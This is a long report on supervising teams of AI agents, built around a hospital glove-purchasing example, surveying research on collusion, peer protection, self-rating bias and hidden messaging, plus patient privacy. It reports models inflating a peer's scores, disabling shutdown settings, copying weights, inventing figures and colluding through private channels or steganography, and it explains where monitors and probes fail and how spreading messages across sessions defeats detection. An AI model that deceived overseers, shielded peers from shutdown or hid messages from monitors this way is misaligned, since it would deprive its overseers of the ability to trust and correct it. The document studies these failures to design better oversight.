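AI subordinates don't normally pay their supervisors, but a supervisor can gain from staying silent without being paid. Suppose its training has taught it to value finishing jobs, and it would lose 8 on the same scale by stopping the glove order to report the price subordinate. A report would then have to be worth at least 8 to the supervisor, or 13 with the buyer's bribe added.

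Training can also make agents more likely to go along with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports in its discussion of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI believes training its agents to work under a supervisor played an important role in making them defer to other agents. If a developer trains a supervisor and its subordinates together and rewards all of them when the job appears to succeed, the reward gives none of them an incentive to expose a shortcut that created that appearance.

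Tirole's model has an exception for a supervisor that bears all the gains and losses from the final outcome and doesn't mind the risk, since it has no reason to cover for a lazy agent. The nearest equivalent for an AI supervisor would be to judge it on whether the wards got the right gloves at the lowest available price, rather than on whether an order went out by Friday. But this requires measuring the true result, and the hospital wants a reader because it often can't do that.

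The analogy is weakest on the remedy, because the hospital can't pay its supervisor 5 for a report. The hospital can write in the standing instructions that reporting a problem counts as doing the job well, but the developer chose the rewards that shaped the model. A developer that rewarded every report in training might get a supervisor that exaggerates small faults. Training agents to be wary of one another can also have side effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic had trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

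Human colluders also need some way to keep each other to their deal, which the principal can try to disrupt. But two copies of one model might both stay silent without exchanging a message or a favour, because they weigh the situation in the same way. Cutting the communication channels between them would not prevent that.

Tirole's conclusion that long relationships help secret deals to last carries over more easily. Tirole thought this could explain why organisations use outside consultants and why some civil servants move between posts. It is also another reason for the hospital to start each reader with no memory of having worked with the subordinates.

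### Models that protect other models

Some evidence suggests that a shared history affects models too. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, Kahn (2026) reported on experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The researchers placed seven models in a fictional company and asked each to evaluate another model or manage the files that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the task honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the researchers did not tell the models to prevent this.

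All seven models protected the other model in some runs. Some inflated its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, and others changed a settings file to disable the shutdown or copied the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when its records described a good working relationship with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task as unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

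For a hospital, the inflated scores are the most relevant result. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, gives more detail on one of these tests, in which the evaluator reads a year of financial data that another agent is responsible for and grades the results from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the shutdown. A supervisor that grades its subordinates' work is in much the same position if it believes a bad grade will get one of them replaced.

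The replication covered five of the models. In most scenarios it confirmed that evaluators protected a peer more when they had worked well with it, but the effect sizes were less stable. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, they also got results different from their published ones. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a supervisor would do today.

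The replication also tested whether models favour other AIs. In some runs, the evaluator graded a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, the evaluators protected people about as much as they protected AI agents. This is evidence that they were generally reluctant to cause harm, rather than loyal to other AIs. The hospital would still receive an inflated grade, whatever the motive.

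A reader of the evaluator's scratchpad would often have discovered that it was protecting a peer. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it wrote in its reasoning that doing so conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead. A supervisor's reasoning is therefore worth reading, but the reader has to be someone or something other than the supervisor.

These experiments used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may behave better. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents obey shutdown requests inserted into recordings of coding work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in any setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in up to 11.7%. Some of the agents that carried on cited unfinished work, which is also a likely motive for a supervisor to keep quiet. But the test covers only an agent's own shutdown,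 so it doesn't show how honestly these models would grade another agent. It also wouldn't catch an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request.

A separate reader can work without the information that seems to cause the problem. The hospital doesn't have to tell it what will happen to a subordinate after a bad verdict, or how well the subordinate has worked with others. The supervisor has to know both, because it decides which subordinate gets the next job.

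### Models that go easy on their own work

The easiest way to check a subordinate is to ask it at the end of its session whether its work was sound. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. A model produced an action, such as a change to a program, and then rated it under different conditions. In one, the model rated the action in the same conversation in which it had produced it. In another, the action appeared in a new conversation, in a message from the user.

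The models tended to rate their work as safer and more correct in the original conversation than in a new one. The effect appeared in all ten models tested, though not for every model on every task. In one setting, a planted instruction led models to write a code change with a security flaw, and they were five times as likely to approve it in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after disclosing it itself.

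Khullar and colleagues used a score called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working code from broken code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working program gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| How GPT-5 rated its own code | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
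| In the same response that produced the code | 0.89 |

The model therefore ranked the wrong program higher in about 1 pair in 100 when it started afresh, and in about 11 pairs in 100 when it rated its code immediately. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for broken code. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The conversation in which the work appeared did affect the ratings. A fresh copy of the price subordinate's model could therefore judge the price comparison without this particular bias.

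It is less clear how much this bias would affect a supervisor. The supervisor normally receives a subordinate's record as outside material, which should protect it from the bias. But it made the plan and wrote the assignments in its own conversation. If it had told the price subordinate to skip any supplier that might cause delay, it would be judging its own instruction when it judged the omission of Supplier D. The bias would probably be strongest if the supervisor resumed the subordinate's session, because the subordinate's work would then look like its own earlier turns. Khullar and colleagues did not test supervisors or long sessions, so these are guesses from simpler cases.

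The hospital can ask the price subordinate the follow-up questions that Guan and colleagues found helpful, but given this result, a separate reader should judge the replies, as in their tests.

Ordinary tests can miss this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when rating GPT-5's code, even when the prompt presented the code as Claude's own earlier work. A developer who tested a self-checking agent on a fixed set of other models' mistakes would therefore overestimate how well the agent would work in use.

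Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming, even though a monitor that approves its own bad work looks as though it is protecting a copy of itself. So if a supervisor doesn't flag a subordinate's misconduct, the hospital can't infer from this alone that the two were colluding.

### A supervisor and an auditor in the same experiment

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, built a simulation with both a supervisor and a separate reader. A working agent, the performer, completed 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up, from market research to a launch plan. The supervisor reviewed the performer's work and could ask for up to three attempts per task. Events such as investors threatening to withdraw funding or part of a survey going missing put the performer under pressure.

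After each attempt, the supervisor updated three scores between −1 and 1 for its trust in the performer, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort in the relationship. A task was complete once satisfaction passed a set threshold. After all the tasks, a separate auditor reviewed the whole history and marked each interaction as deceptive or honest.

The auditor found that all 11 models that played the performer were deceptive. The rate ranged from 21% of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was false information, such as invented figures, and a smaller part was concealment or evasion. More pressure generally led to more deception, although GPT-4o became more honest at the highest pressure level.

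The supervisor was only partly fooled, since it had the least trust in the models that the auditor found most deceptive. Part of this agreement was built into the experiment, because both were told that presenting outside data as the company's own was deception. The main results also compare average trust with average deception, not the individual cases that each reader caught, so the hospital can't use them to work out how many of the auditor's cases the supervisor missed.

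The supervisor struggled mainly with what to do about its suspicions. It repeatedly warned the performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify its sources properly, but Gemini kept citing them wrongly and began to claim that it had "internalized the requirements". Xu and colleagues found that performers often ignored the supervisor's feedback, and that small departures from the rules could grow into invented facts unless the supervisor explicitly corrected them. The supervisor was also told in its instructions that real managers accept imperfect but useful work, which is a poor rule for an auditor even if it is sensible advice for finishing a project.

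The auditor could also see the whole history, while the supervisor saw the latest exchanges in full but only summaries of earlier ones. To test whether the whole history helped, Xu and colleagues gave the auditor only the step that followed each event. The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive cases when it had the whole history. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases were subtle omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event that prompted them.

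That is a modest gain, and it came from giving one reader more text. A supervisor with the full history might have achieved some of it too. The narrower lesson for the hospital is that a reader should see the subordinate's earlier work before judging its latest answer. For example, the price subordinate might cite in June a discount it invented in March, and the June record alone would not look suspicious.

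### When two readers make the same mistakes

How much a hospital gains from a second reader depends on how often both readers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 20% of dishonest price comparisons. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same comparison in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss the same 20%, which is no better than using one reader.

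Most pairs of readers will be somewhere in between. For two readers with the same miss rate *m*, the share that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The table uses this formula for two equally good readers and adds a weaker reader whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's.

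| Second reader | Misses on its own | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, unrelated mistakes | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Equally good, partly similar mistakes | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Equally good, identical mistakes | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Weaker, unrelated mistakes | 40% | 0 | 8% |

The last row shows why a weaker model can be the better second reader. The weaker model misses twice as many bad comparisons as the first reader, but the pair does better than two strong readers whose mistakes are partly correlated. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's, the second reader could miss up to 60% of bad comparisons before the pair did as badly as those two strong readers.

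Copies of a model may share mistakes. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text written by themselves or by related models, and other work in which models' preference for their own answers caused the most trouble when those answers were wrong. If the price subordinate's model tends to accept a tedious registration as a good reason to skip a supplier, a reader running on the same model may accept it too. A fresh conversation removes the model's bias towards its own earlier turns but doesn't change which reasons it finds convincing.

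The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a related argument about misconduct that depends on the situation. A line in a shared file or on a common website could set off the same misbehaviour in every copy of a model that reads it, including a monitor that comes across the line in the record. The foundation therefore recommends that monitors always be different models, which it says is already usual, and ideally from different families, which is less common. It gives no figure the hospital could use for *ρ*, which measures how strongly readers' mistakes are related.

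The main objection to an unfamiliar reader is that it may understand less. A model from another company may not recognise the abbreviations a subordinate uses in its notes, or may mistake its usual way of reasoning for evasion. A small reader might also be easier to persuade and more inclined to protect the subordinate. Howe and Carroll's small reader accepted excuses that a stronger one rejected. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, smaller models in the Qwen 3.5 family tended to protect their peers more than larger ones did, though not at every step in size.

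Different companies' models also learn from much of the same text and may fail on the same hard cases. No reader can catch an omission that leaves no trace in the record. So the 4% in the table is probably too optimistic, even for unrelated models.

Two readers that differ more also raise more false alarms together. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest comparisons and the hospital investigates whenever either one flags something, two identical readers will flag 5%, while two readers with unrelated mistakes will flag 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

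On balance, these arguments favour a strong reader from another family if the hospital can get one. If the only available reader from another family is much weaker, the hospital should use it as a second reader alongside a fresh copy of a strong model, not on its own. The hospital can estimate *ρ* for its own records by planting faults in a few hundred finished comparisons and counting how many both readers miss.

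### Who receives the verdict

A separate reader solves little if it reports only to the supervisor. The supervisor could ignore the warning for the same reasons it might have ignored the evidence. In Tirole's terms, the hospital would have added another inspector, but the same person would still decide whether the owner hears about the faults.

The verdict should therefore go to a log that purchasing staff can read and the supervisor can't edit. The supervisor can also receive a copy, since it can still get the comparison redone fastest. If it goes ahead with the order despite a warning, staff can see both the warning and the decision.

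The people who run the system can also turn off a reader. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A hospital might do the same during a trial run with imaginary orders, but an agent that finds a way to reach a real supplier can place a real order. To prevent this, the ordering software could refuse any purchase that arrives without the reader's verdict.

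## Detecting collusion and hidden messages among subordinates

The best argument for reading all the subordinates' records together is that actions that look innocent in separate records can add up to serious harm. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 relied on this in the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites a later experiment in which Makins and colleagues divided an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

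The hospital does know this about its own agents, because its supervisor started them. Suppose the price subordinate leaves out Supplier D because the registration is tedious, the e-mail subordinate files D's discount offer as advertising, and the patient-use subordinate recommends a pack size that only Supplier B sells. Each lapse is small and has a plausible excuse, but a reader with all three records can see that every lapse favours Supplier B. That is a good reason to investigate, although it doesn't prove that the subordinates agreed on anything.

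### Harm that no agent planned

Agents can also do harm together without any of them intending it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, agents wrote a business proposal for a scenario based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

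With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams generally did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In one example from Shen and colleagues' summary of the study, a bank wants higher profits from consumer loans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed a financial health programme instead. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

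An AI judge gave these ethics scores, but human raters working blind also preferred the single agents' proposals, scoring them 0.72 on average, compared with 0.38 for the teams' proposals. Single agents refused more often, which accounted for about 22% of the gap. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 team designs with 3 to 16 agents and found that a team's structure made little difference.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did those jobs without considering the purpose of the proposal. Agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

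A reader that opened only the web-search agent's record would find nothing wrong, because the objection is in another agent's record. The reader needs both records to see that the team dropped the objection. The hospital could therefore ask its reader to list every concern that a subordinate raised and check whether anyone answered it. This might not be enough, since the simple review steps that Shen and colleagues added to their teams did not close the gap.

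The problem also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to less than 0.05 on the business proposals and almost disappeared on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. All of these models date from 2025, so the study is better evidence for testing each team than for predicting how a team of current models would behave.

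### Collusion in plain sight

Agents can collude without a secret code by agreeing to leave out information. Suppose the e-mail subordinate and the price subordinate agree not to mention Supplier D's discount. The e-mail subordinate reports that D delivered late twice this year, and the price subordinate reports that Supplier B was the cheapest it had checked. Both statements are true, so a supervisor that only checks each statement for accuracy will miss the collusion.

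Mohsin and Rahman measured how much a reader can learn from what agents say openly. They simulated committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some members had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option, and they usually had a private channel for planning. In 57% of 1,000 attempts, none of these members argued for that option in public before the vote. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a reader that knew every member's public position in every round would have caught only 5% of the attempts. In a second set of simulations, about approving software changes, it would have caught 36%.

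These limits apply to a reader that can't see the private channel. The hospital can log every channel it provides, and a reader that opened the colluders' private messages would have had a much easier job. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators could read what the agents wrote in a channel that OpenAI hadn't planned. Finding and logging such channels is probably a better first step than looking for codes.

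### Judging agents by their results

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, looked at what agents achieved as well as what they said. They used cooperative jobs, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software tasks and transferring patients between hospitals, for which a program can calculate the value of any combination of choices. An agent's regret is the amount by which it could have done better if it had chosen differently and everyone else had done the same as before. The advantage of a suspected group is

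*A* = *R*(others) − *R*(group)

where *R* is the average regret of the agents outside or inside the group. If two suspected agents each fall 1 point short of their best possible result and the other two each fall 4 points short, the advantage is 3. Groups can also get ahead by luck, so the researchers compared each result with runs in which all the agents shared one public channel.

In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary instructions got a private channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but an AI judge that read the conversations raised its collusion score by a full point out of five for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, each count rose to 15. Some agents planned to collude but then often acted honestly, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Reading messages alone can therefore miss collusion or flag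 plans that agents don't carry out.

A rise in 11 models is weak evidence on its own, since random variation would produce a rise in about half the models. A private channel also gives two agents more room to coordinate honestly, and the experiment couldn't separate this from the effect of secrecy. The method is also limited in practice because the auditor has to know which agents to suspect and what the best result would have been.

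For glove orders, the hospital could find out the second of these by checking all six suppliers itself for a small random sample of jobs. If the subordinates consistently spent more than necessary and the extra money went to Supplier B, the hospital would have evidence of a problem without reading any messages. It could then open the records to look for the cause.

*Colosseum* also suggests looking first at the agent in charge of shared resources. In the patient-transfer job, groups that included that agent achieved their aims more reliably than groups without it. The nearest equivalent at the hospital is the subordinate that places orders, because no scheme can cost the hospital money until that agent buys something.

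### Looking for statistical dependence

The hospital can also check whether one subordinate's behaviour predicts another's in ways that the job doesn't explain. The usual measure is mutual information,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

where *X* could be some feature of the e-mail subordinate's messages and *Y* the price subordinate's choice of supplier. Suppose the feature is present in half the jobs and the price subordinate chooses Supplier B in half of them. If the two are unrelated, the mutual information is 0. If the feature always predicts the choice, it is 1 bit. If the prediction is right three times out of four, it is about 0.19 bits.

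The actions of honest subordinates depend on each other too. If the e-mail subordinate reports that Supplier B is having a sale, the price subordinate ought to choose B more often. The hospital would therefore need many similar jobs where it believes the subordinates were honest, so that it could compare the dependence it finds with the level in those jobs. It would also have to allow for the number of pairs it tests. Twenty subordinates form 190 pairs, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate for each pair would produce about two false alarms even if every subordinate were honest.

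*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) describes a detector based on this idea. Steganalysis is the search for hidden messages. The detector combines mutual information with statistics on wording, timing and tool use, and its alarm threshold is set from honest runs. It is meant for agents that belong to different organisations, such as the hospital's e-mail subordinate and the supplier's sales agent, where neither side can read the other's reasoning. Nobody can yet say how well it works, because the figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders.

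### Reading collusion from activations

If the hospital runs an open-weight model, it can also apply probes to the agents' activations, the model's internal numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four-agent committees in which two agents had instructions to collude. Their benchmark, NARCBench, tests whether the probes also work on other kinds of collusion.

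The probe gives each agent a score, and the reader has to turn the four scores into one verdict about the group. One method simply takes the highest score. Another compares the two highest scores with the two lowest:

*S* = ½(*s*₁ + *s*₂) − ½(*s*₃ + *s*₄)

Scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0 give a result of 4, which suggests that two agents differ from the others. Four scores of 5 give 0, so this method would miss a group in which everyone colludes, but looking at the highest score would catch it. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best for every model and task.

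They report AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table gives the result for the best method in each test.

| Kind of collusion | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Committee discussions like those used in training | 1.00 on all four models |
| A card game in which one agent secretly signals to a partner through table talk | 0.99 to 1.00, depending on the model |
| New kinds of work, such as code review and news editing | 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model |
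| Agents that approved each other's work without proper checks, with no instruction to collude | 0.73, on the one model tested |

The card game is the most encouraging result. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games even after seeing examples of the probes' training data. The results for new kinds of work are less useful than they look. On Llama-3.1-70B, the highest-scoring model in that row, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 1 job in 100 involved collusion, 10,000 jobs would produce 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Picking the best method afterwards also makes the probes look better than they would in practice, since a hospital would have to choose one in advance. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. On Qwen3-32B, the best score on new kinds of work fell from 0.88 with four agents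 to between 0.64 and 0.74 with eight.

In the last test, a software fault prevented two agents from sending each other enough material to check. At least one of them behaved collusively in 229 of 480 rounds, but their written justifications revealed this in only two. Three of the five methods did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues caution that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

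Mohsin and Rahman think even the perfect scores are misleading. In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused. A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's couldn't tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe also trained on refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC dropped to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

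A detector can also do well on this kind of test using simple clues. A program that used only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.88. A rule that flagged any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99, but it could be applied only after the vote.

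The decision to collude does leave some trace in the activations. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to collude, and trained another probe on the results. It scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers without an instruction to collude, and caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. When the researchers trained the goal into the model instead of giving an instruction, probes identified the colluders almost perfectly.

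A probe that mainly detects instructions adds little for a supervisor with full read access, because the instructions are already in the record. It might also flag an honest agent, such as a subordinate that refused a supplier's e-mailed request to favour Supplier B. Probes would help most where the instructions are encrypted, though only the provider could run them in that case.

### The prisoners' problem

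Agents that know someone reads their messages are in a situation that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in the 1980s. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them. Encrypting the letters would alert him, so they have to hide their messages in ordinary-looking letters, which researchers call steganography. In the hospital, the subordinates would be the prisoners and the supervisor would be the warden.

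Whether the warden can notice anything depends on how much the letters differ from ordinary ones. Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, proposed measuring this by relative entropy:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that an honest agent writes the text *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that an agent with a hidden message writes it. *D* is measured in nats and is 0 if the two agents are equally likely to write any given text.

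Ghanem uses this measure to show how well any reader could do. A reader in effect divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate only as far as message-bearing texts fall into the flagged group more often than ordinary ones do, and a standard result in probability theory, Pinsker's inequality, limits that difference. So

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(*D* / 2)

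If each message has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from ordinary text, a reader's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 0.1, the square root of half the divergence. A reader with a false alarm rate of 1% therefore catches at most 11% of such messages. The divergences of independent messages add up, so this limit rises as the reader considers more of them together.

| Messages read together | Total difference in nats | Largest possible gain over the false alarm rate |
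|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 10 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.2 | 32 points |
| 25 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| 50 | 1 | 71 points |
| 100 | 2 | No useful limit |

This is a strong mathematical reason to read records together. Giving the reader a fresh context for each record protects it from persuasion, but also prevents evidence from accumulating across records. A reader that starts again after every ten messages cannot gain more than 32 points on any batch, and Ghanem expects agents to be able to exploit this limit by spreading a message over several sessions. One remedy is to keep statistics about each agent between sessions but discard the text, so that weak evidence accumulates and old excuses do not carry over.

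If the difference is zero, no reader can beat chance, however many messages it collects. When the difference is above zero, the table's limits assume a reader that knows exactly how honest and dishonest agents write. A real reader has to estimate this, so it will do worse.

Agents can usually make hidden messages harder to notice by sending less, and they may not need to send much. Naming one of the hospital's six suppliers takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6). But this limit on detection applies only to the evidence the reader can see. If the reader can also open the scratchpads, the agents have to keep those looking ordinary too, and a subordinate may need to reason in writing about how to hide or recover a message. That reasoning might reveal the collusion even if the messages don't.

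### How well models can hide messages

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, first applied these ideas to language models in a systematic way. They explained when hiding would pay with a simple sum. Let an agent's total reward be

*J* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is its reward for the main goal and *h* covers the rules it should follow on the way. Suppose honest work earns 10, collusion raises that to 14, and getting caught costs 8. Honest agents end up with 10, agents that collude openly with 6, and agents that collude secretly with 14. An agent doesn't need any wish to deceive for training to push it towards the last of these. It is also one reason why punishing what a reader finds can teach agents to hide.

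Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that read only the messages between agents from monitors that can also inspect each agent's internal state. A supervisor with full read access falls between the two, because it can read scratchpads and memory but not activations. The paper also distinguishes passive monitors from active ones, which can change or insert messages. In their tests, models still had limited steganographic skills, but GPT-4 was much better than earlier models, and the ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable models to detect them.

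In more recent results, models' ability to hide messages depends on whether they have tools. *NEST* (February 2026) found that the best models at the time couldn't reliably hide one line of reasoning inside another. But *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, June 2026) reported that agents able to write and run code showed a strong ability to implement steganographic schemes. The two results are compatible, since a program can do precise calculations that a model can't do reliably in its own text. In one of the June experiments, the failures occurred because the agents resisted a planted instruction to hide messages.

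These experiments measure what agents can do when asked, not how often subordinates in ordinary products would try. Still, the tests in *NEST* are worth repeating, because the paper is ten months old and the UK AI Security Institute has since found that newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down.

Given the finding about tools, the hospital can also check the code its subordinates run. If the harness logs all of that code, the log will include any program a subordinate used to hide a message. The message might look ordinary, but comparing glove prices rarely requires a custom program that rewrites outgoing text. The simplest precaution is to prevent the e-mail and price subordinates from running code.

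### Summaries and shared memory

The hospital's subordinates may be unable to write to one another directly, but the supervisor can carry messages between them. If it quotes part of the e-mail subordinate's report in the price subordinate's assignment, it passes on any message hidden in that part, possibly without noticing.

Full read access could widen this channel. A supervisor that has read the whole record can repeat a phrase or detail from anywhere in 200,000 tokens, rather than only from a 500-token final message. Summarizing instead of quoting changes the wording, but a good summary keeps the facts. If the e-mail subordinate reports D's late deliveries but omits D's discount, the supervisor's summary will be misleading in the same way and will also carry the supervisor's authority.

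Shared memory lets agents communicate even if they never run at the same time. A note that one subordinate saves in March can reach another in June. Ghanem's proposed tests give agents persistent memory because colluders could use it to keep an arrangement going from one session to the next. Provenance records would show who wrote the note, but to trace its influence the hospital would also have to log which agents opened it.

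A separate reader that gives its verdict in a fixed format passes on far less information than the supervisor would. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit. A verdict that names one of 20 rules and one of 10,000 log entries carries about 18 bits, enough to name a supplier but not to repeat an argument. The supervisor can't restrict itself this way because it has to give subordinates usable instructions.

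### Rewriting messages and closing channels

Software can rewrite every message before another agent sees it, which removes signals that depend on exact wording. Motwani and colleagues consider this insufficient because signals carried by the meaning survive, and they report that rewriting often makes agents worse at their tasks. A rewriter could also introduce errors, such as changing "boxes of 100" to "100 boxes".

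Rewriting may be more useful as a test. The hospital could repeat some finished price comparisons with the e-mail subordinate's messages reworded but the facts unchanged. If the price subordinate switched suppliers more often than it does when the hospital repeats the job with the original messages, something other than the facts must have influenced it. The cause might be an innocent change of emphasis, so the result would justify only a closer look. The hospital should keep the original messages in the log, because rewriting could remove the evidence.

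Fixed formats restrict hidden messages more tightly. Suppose the price subordinate can send only a form with one of six suppliers, a whole-dollar price between $20 and $60, and one of five delivery days. There are 6 × 41 × 5 = 1,230 possible answers, so the form can carry about 10 bits. Software can check the price and delivery day against the catalogue pages in the log, so the subordinate can freely choose only the supplier. Ghanem also expects tools that accept only structured input and standardize it to leave less room for hidden messages than tools that accept free text.

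But an agent that can only fill in a form can't explain that two suppliers quote different box sizes, or warn that somebody has left out Supplier D. A format that keeps colluders from communicating would also block honest warnings, which sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments when they came early enough.

Closing channels has a similar drawback. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared data. They recommend both, along with tighter control of the most powerful agents, but they also want to preserve ways for agents to check each other's work. If every message goes through the supervisor, a single misleading summary can reach everyone, and no subordinate can correct it.

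The easiest measure is to tell agents not to collude. Motwani and colleagues propose specific instructions as one defence, but Rose and colleagues cite later work in which prohibitions alone didn't prevent collusion when agents were under pressure to get results. An instruction may still help a supervisor that reads its subordinates' scratchpads, because a subordinate that breaks a clear rule is more likely to discuss the rule there.

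The hospital could combine a fixed form with one free-text field for problems. The form would go to the supervisor and the other subordinates, while the free text would go only to the separate reader and the purchasing staff. A subordinate could then report that Supplier D was missing without being able to send free text to its peers. The supervisor would learn of the problem later than if it read the free text itself, so the ordering software would have to hold the purchase until someone had dealt with the report.

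## Limiting the private information the supervisor collects

The hospital's patient-use subordinate opens lists of patients, treatments and allergies to work out how many gloves the wards need. The supervisor needs only the totals, but with full read access it also gets the lists and everything the subordinate wrote about them. All of this stays in the supervisor's context while it writes instructions for the other subordinates. This can violate patients' privacy even if the data never leaves the hospital's servers.

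### When information reaches the wrong reader

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy depends on contextual integrity, which requires that information be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient tells a nurse about a latex allergy so that staff will use other gloves. Many of the ward's staff can know about the allergy without harming the patient's privacy, but a supplier shouldn't keep it in its customer files.

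*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes each flow of information by five features, following Nissenbaum. The last, the transmission principle, covers how and why the sender may share the information. The table traces information about one patient's allergy through the hospital's agents.

| Feature | Ward to subordinate | Subordinate to supervisor | Supervisor to ordering subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The ward's record system | The patient-use subordinate | The supervisor |
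| Recipient | The patient-use subordinate | The supervisor | The ordering subordinate |
| Person concerned | The patient in bed 6 | The same patient | The same patient |
| Type of information | Allergy and gloves used | A scratchpad that mentions both | "Latex-free, for the allergic patient in bed 6" |
| Transmission principle | To count stock | To check for misconduct | To place an order |

The first flow is easy to defend, since something has to count the gloves. The flow to the ordering subordinate breaks the norms, because an order needs only a product and a quantity, and the remark about bed 6 could appear in the supplier's delivery notes. The flow to the supervisor is harder to judge. Hospitals already let auditors open patient files under a duty of confidentiality, so checking agents for misconduct might be an acceptable purpose too. Somebody has to decide whether it is, because the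 theory doesn't supply the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), computer scientists first took norms from legislation and later surveyed people about which flows they considered appropriate.

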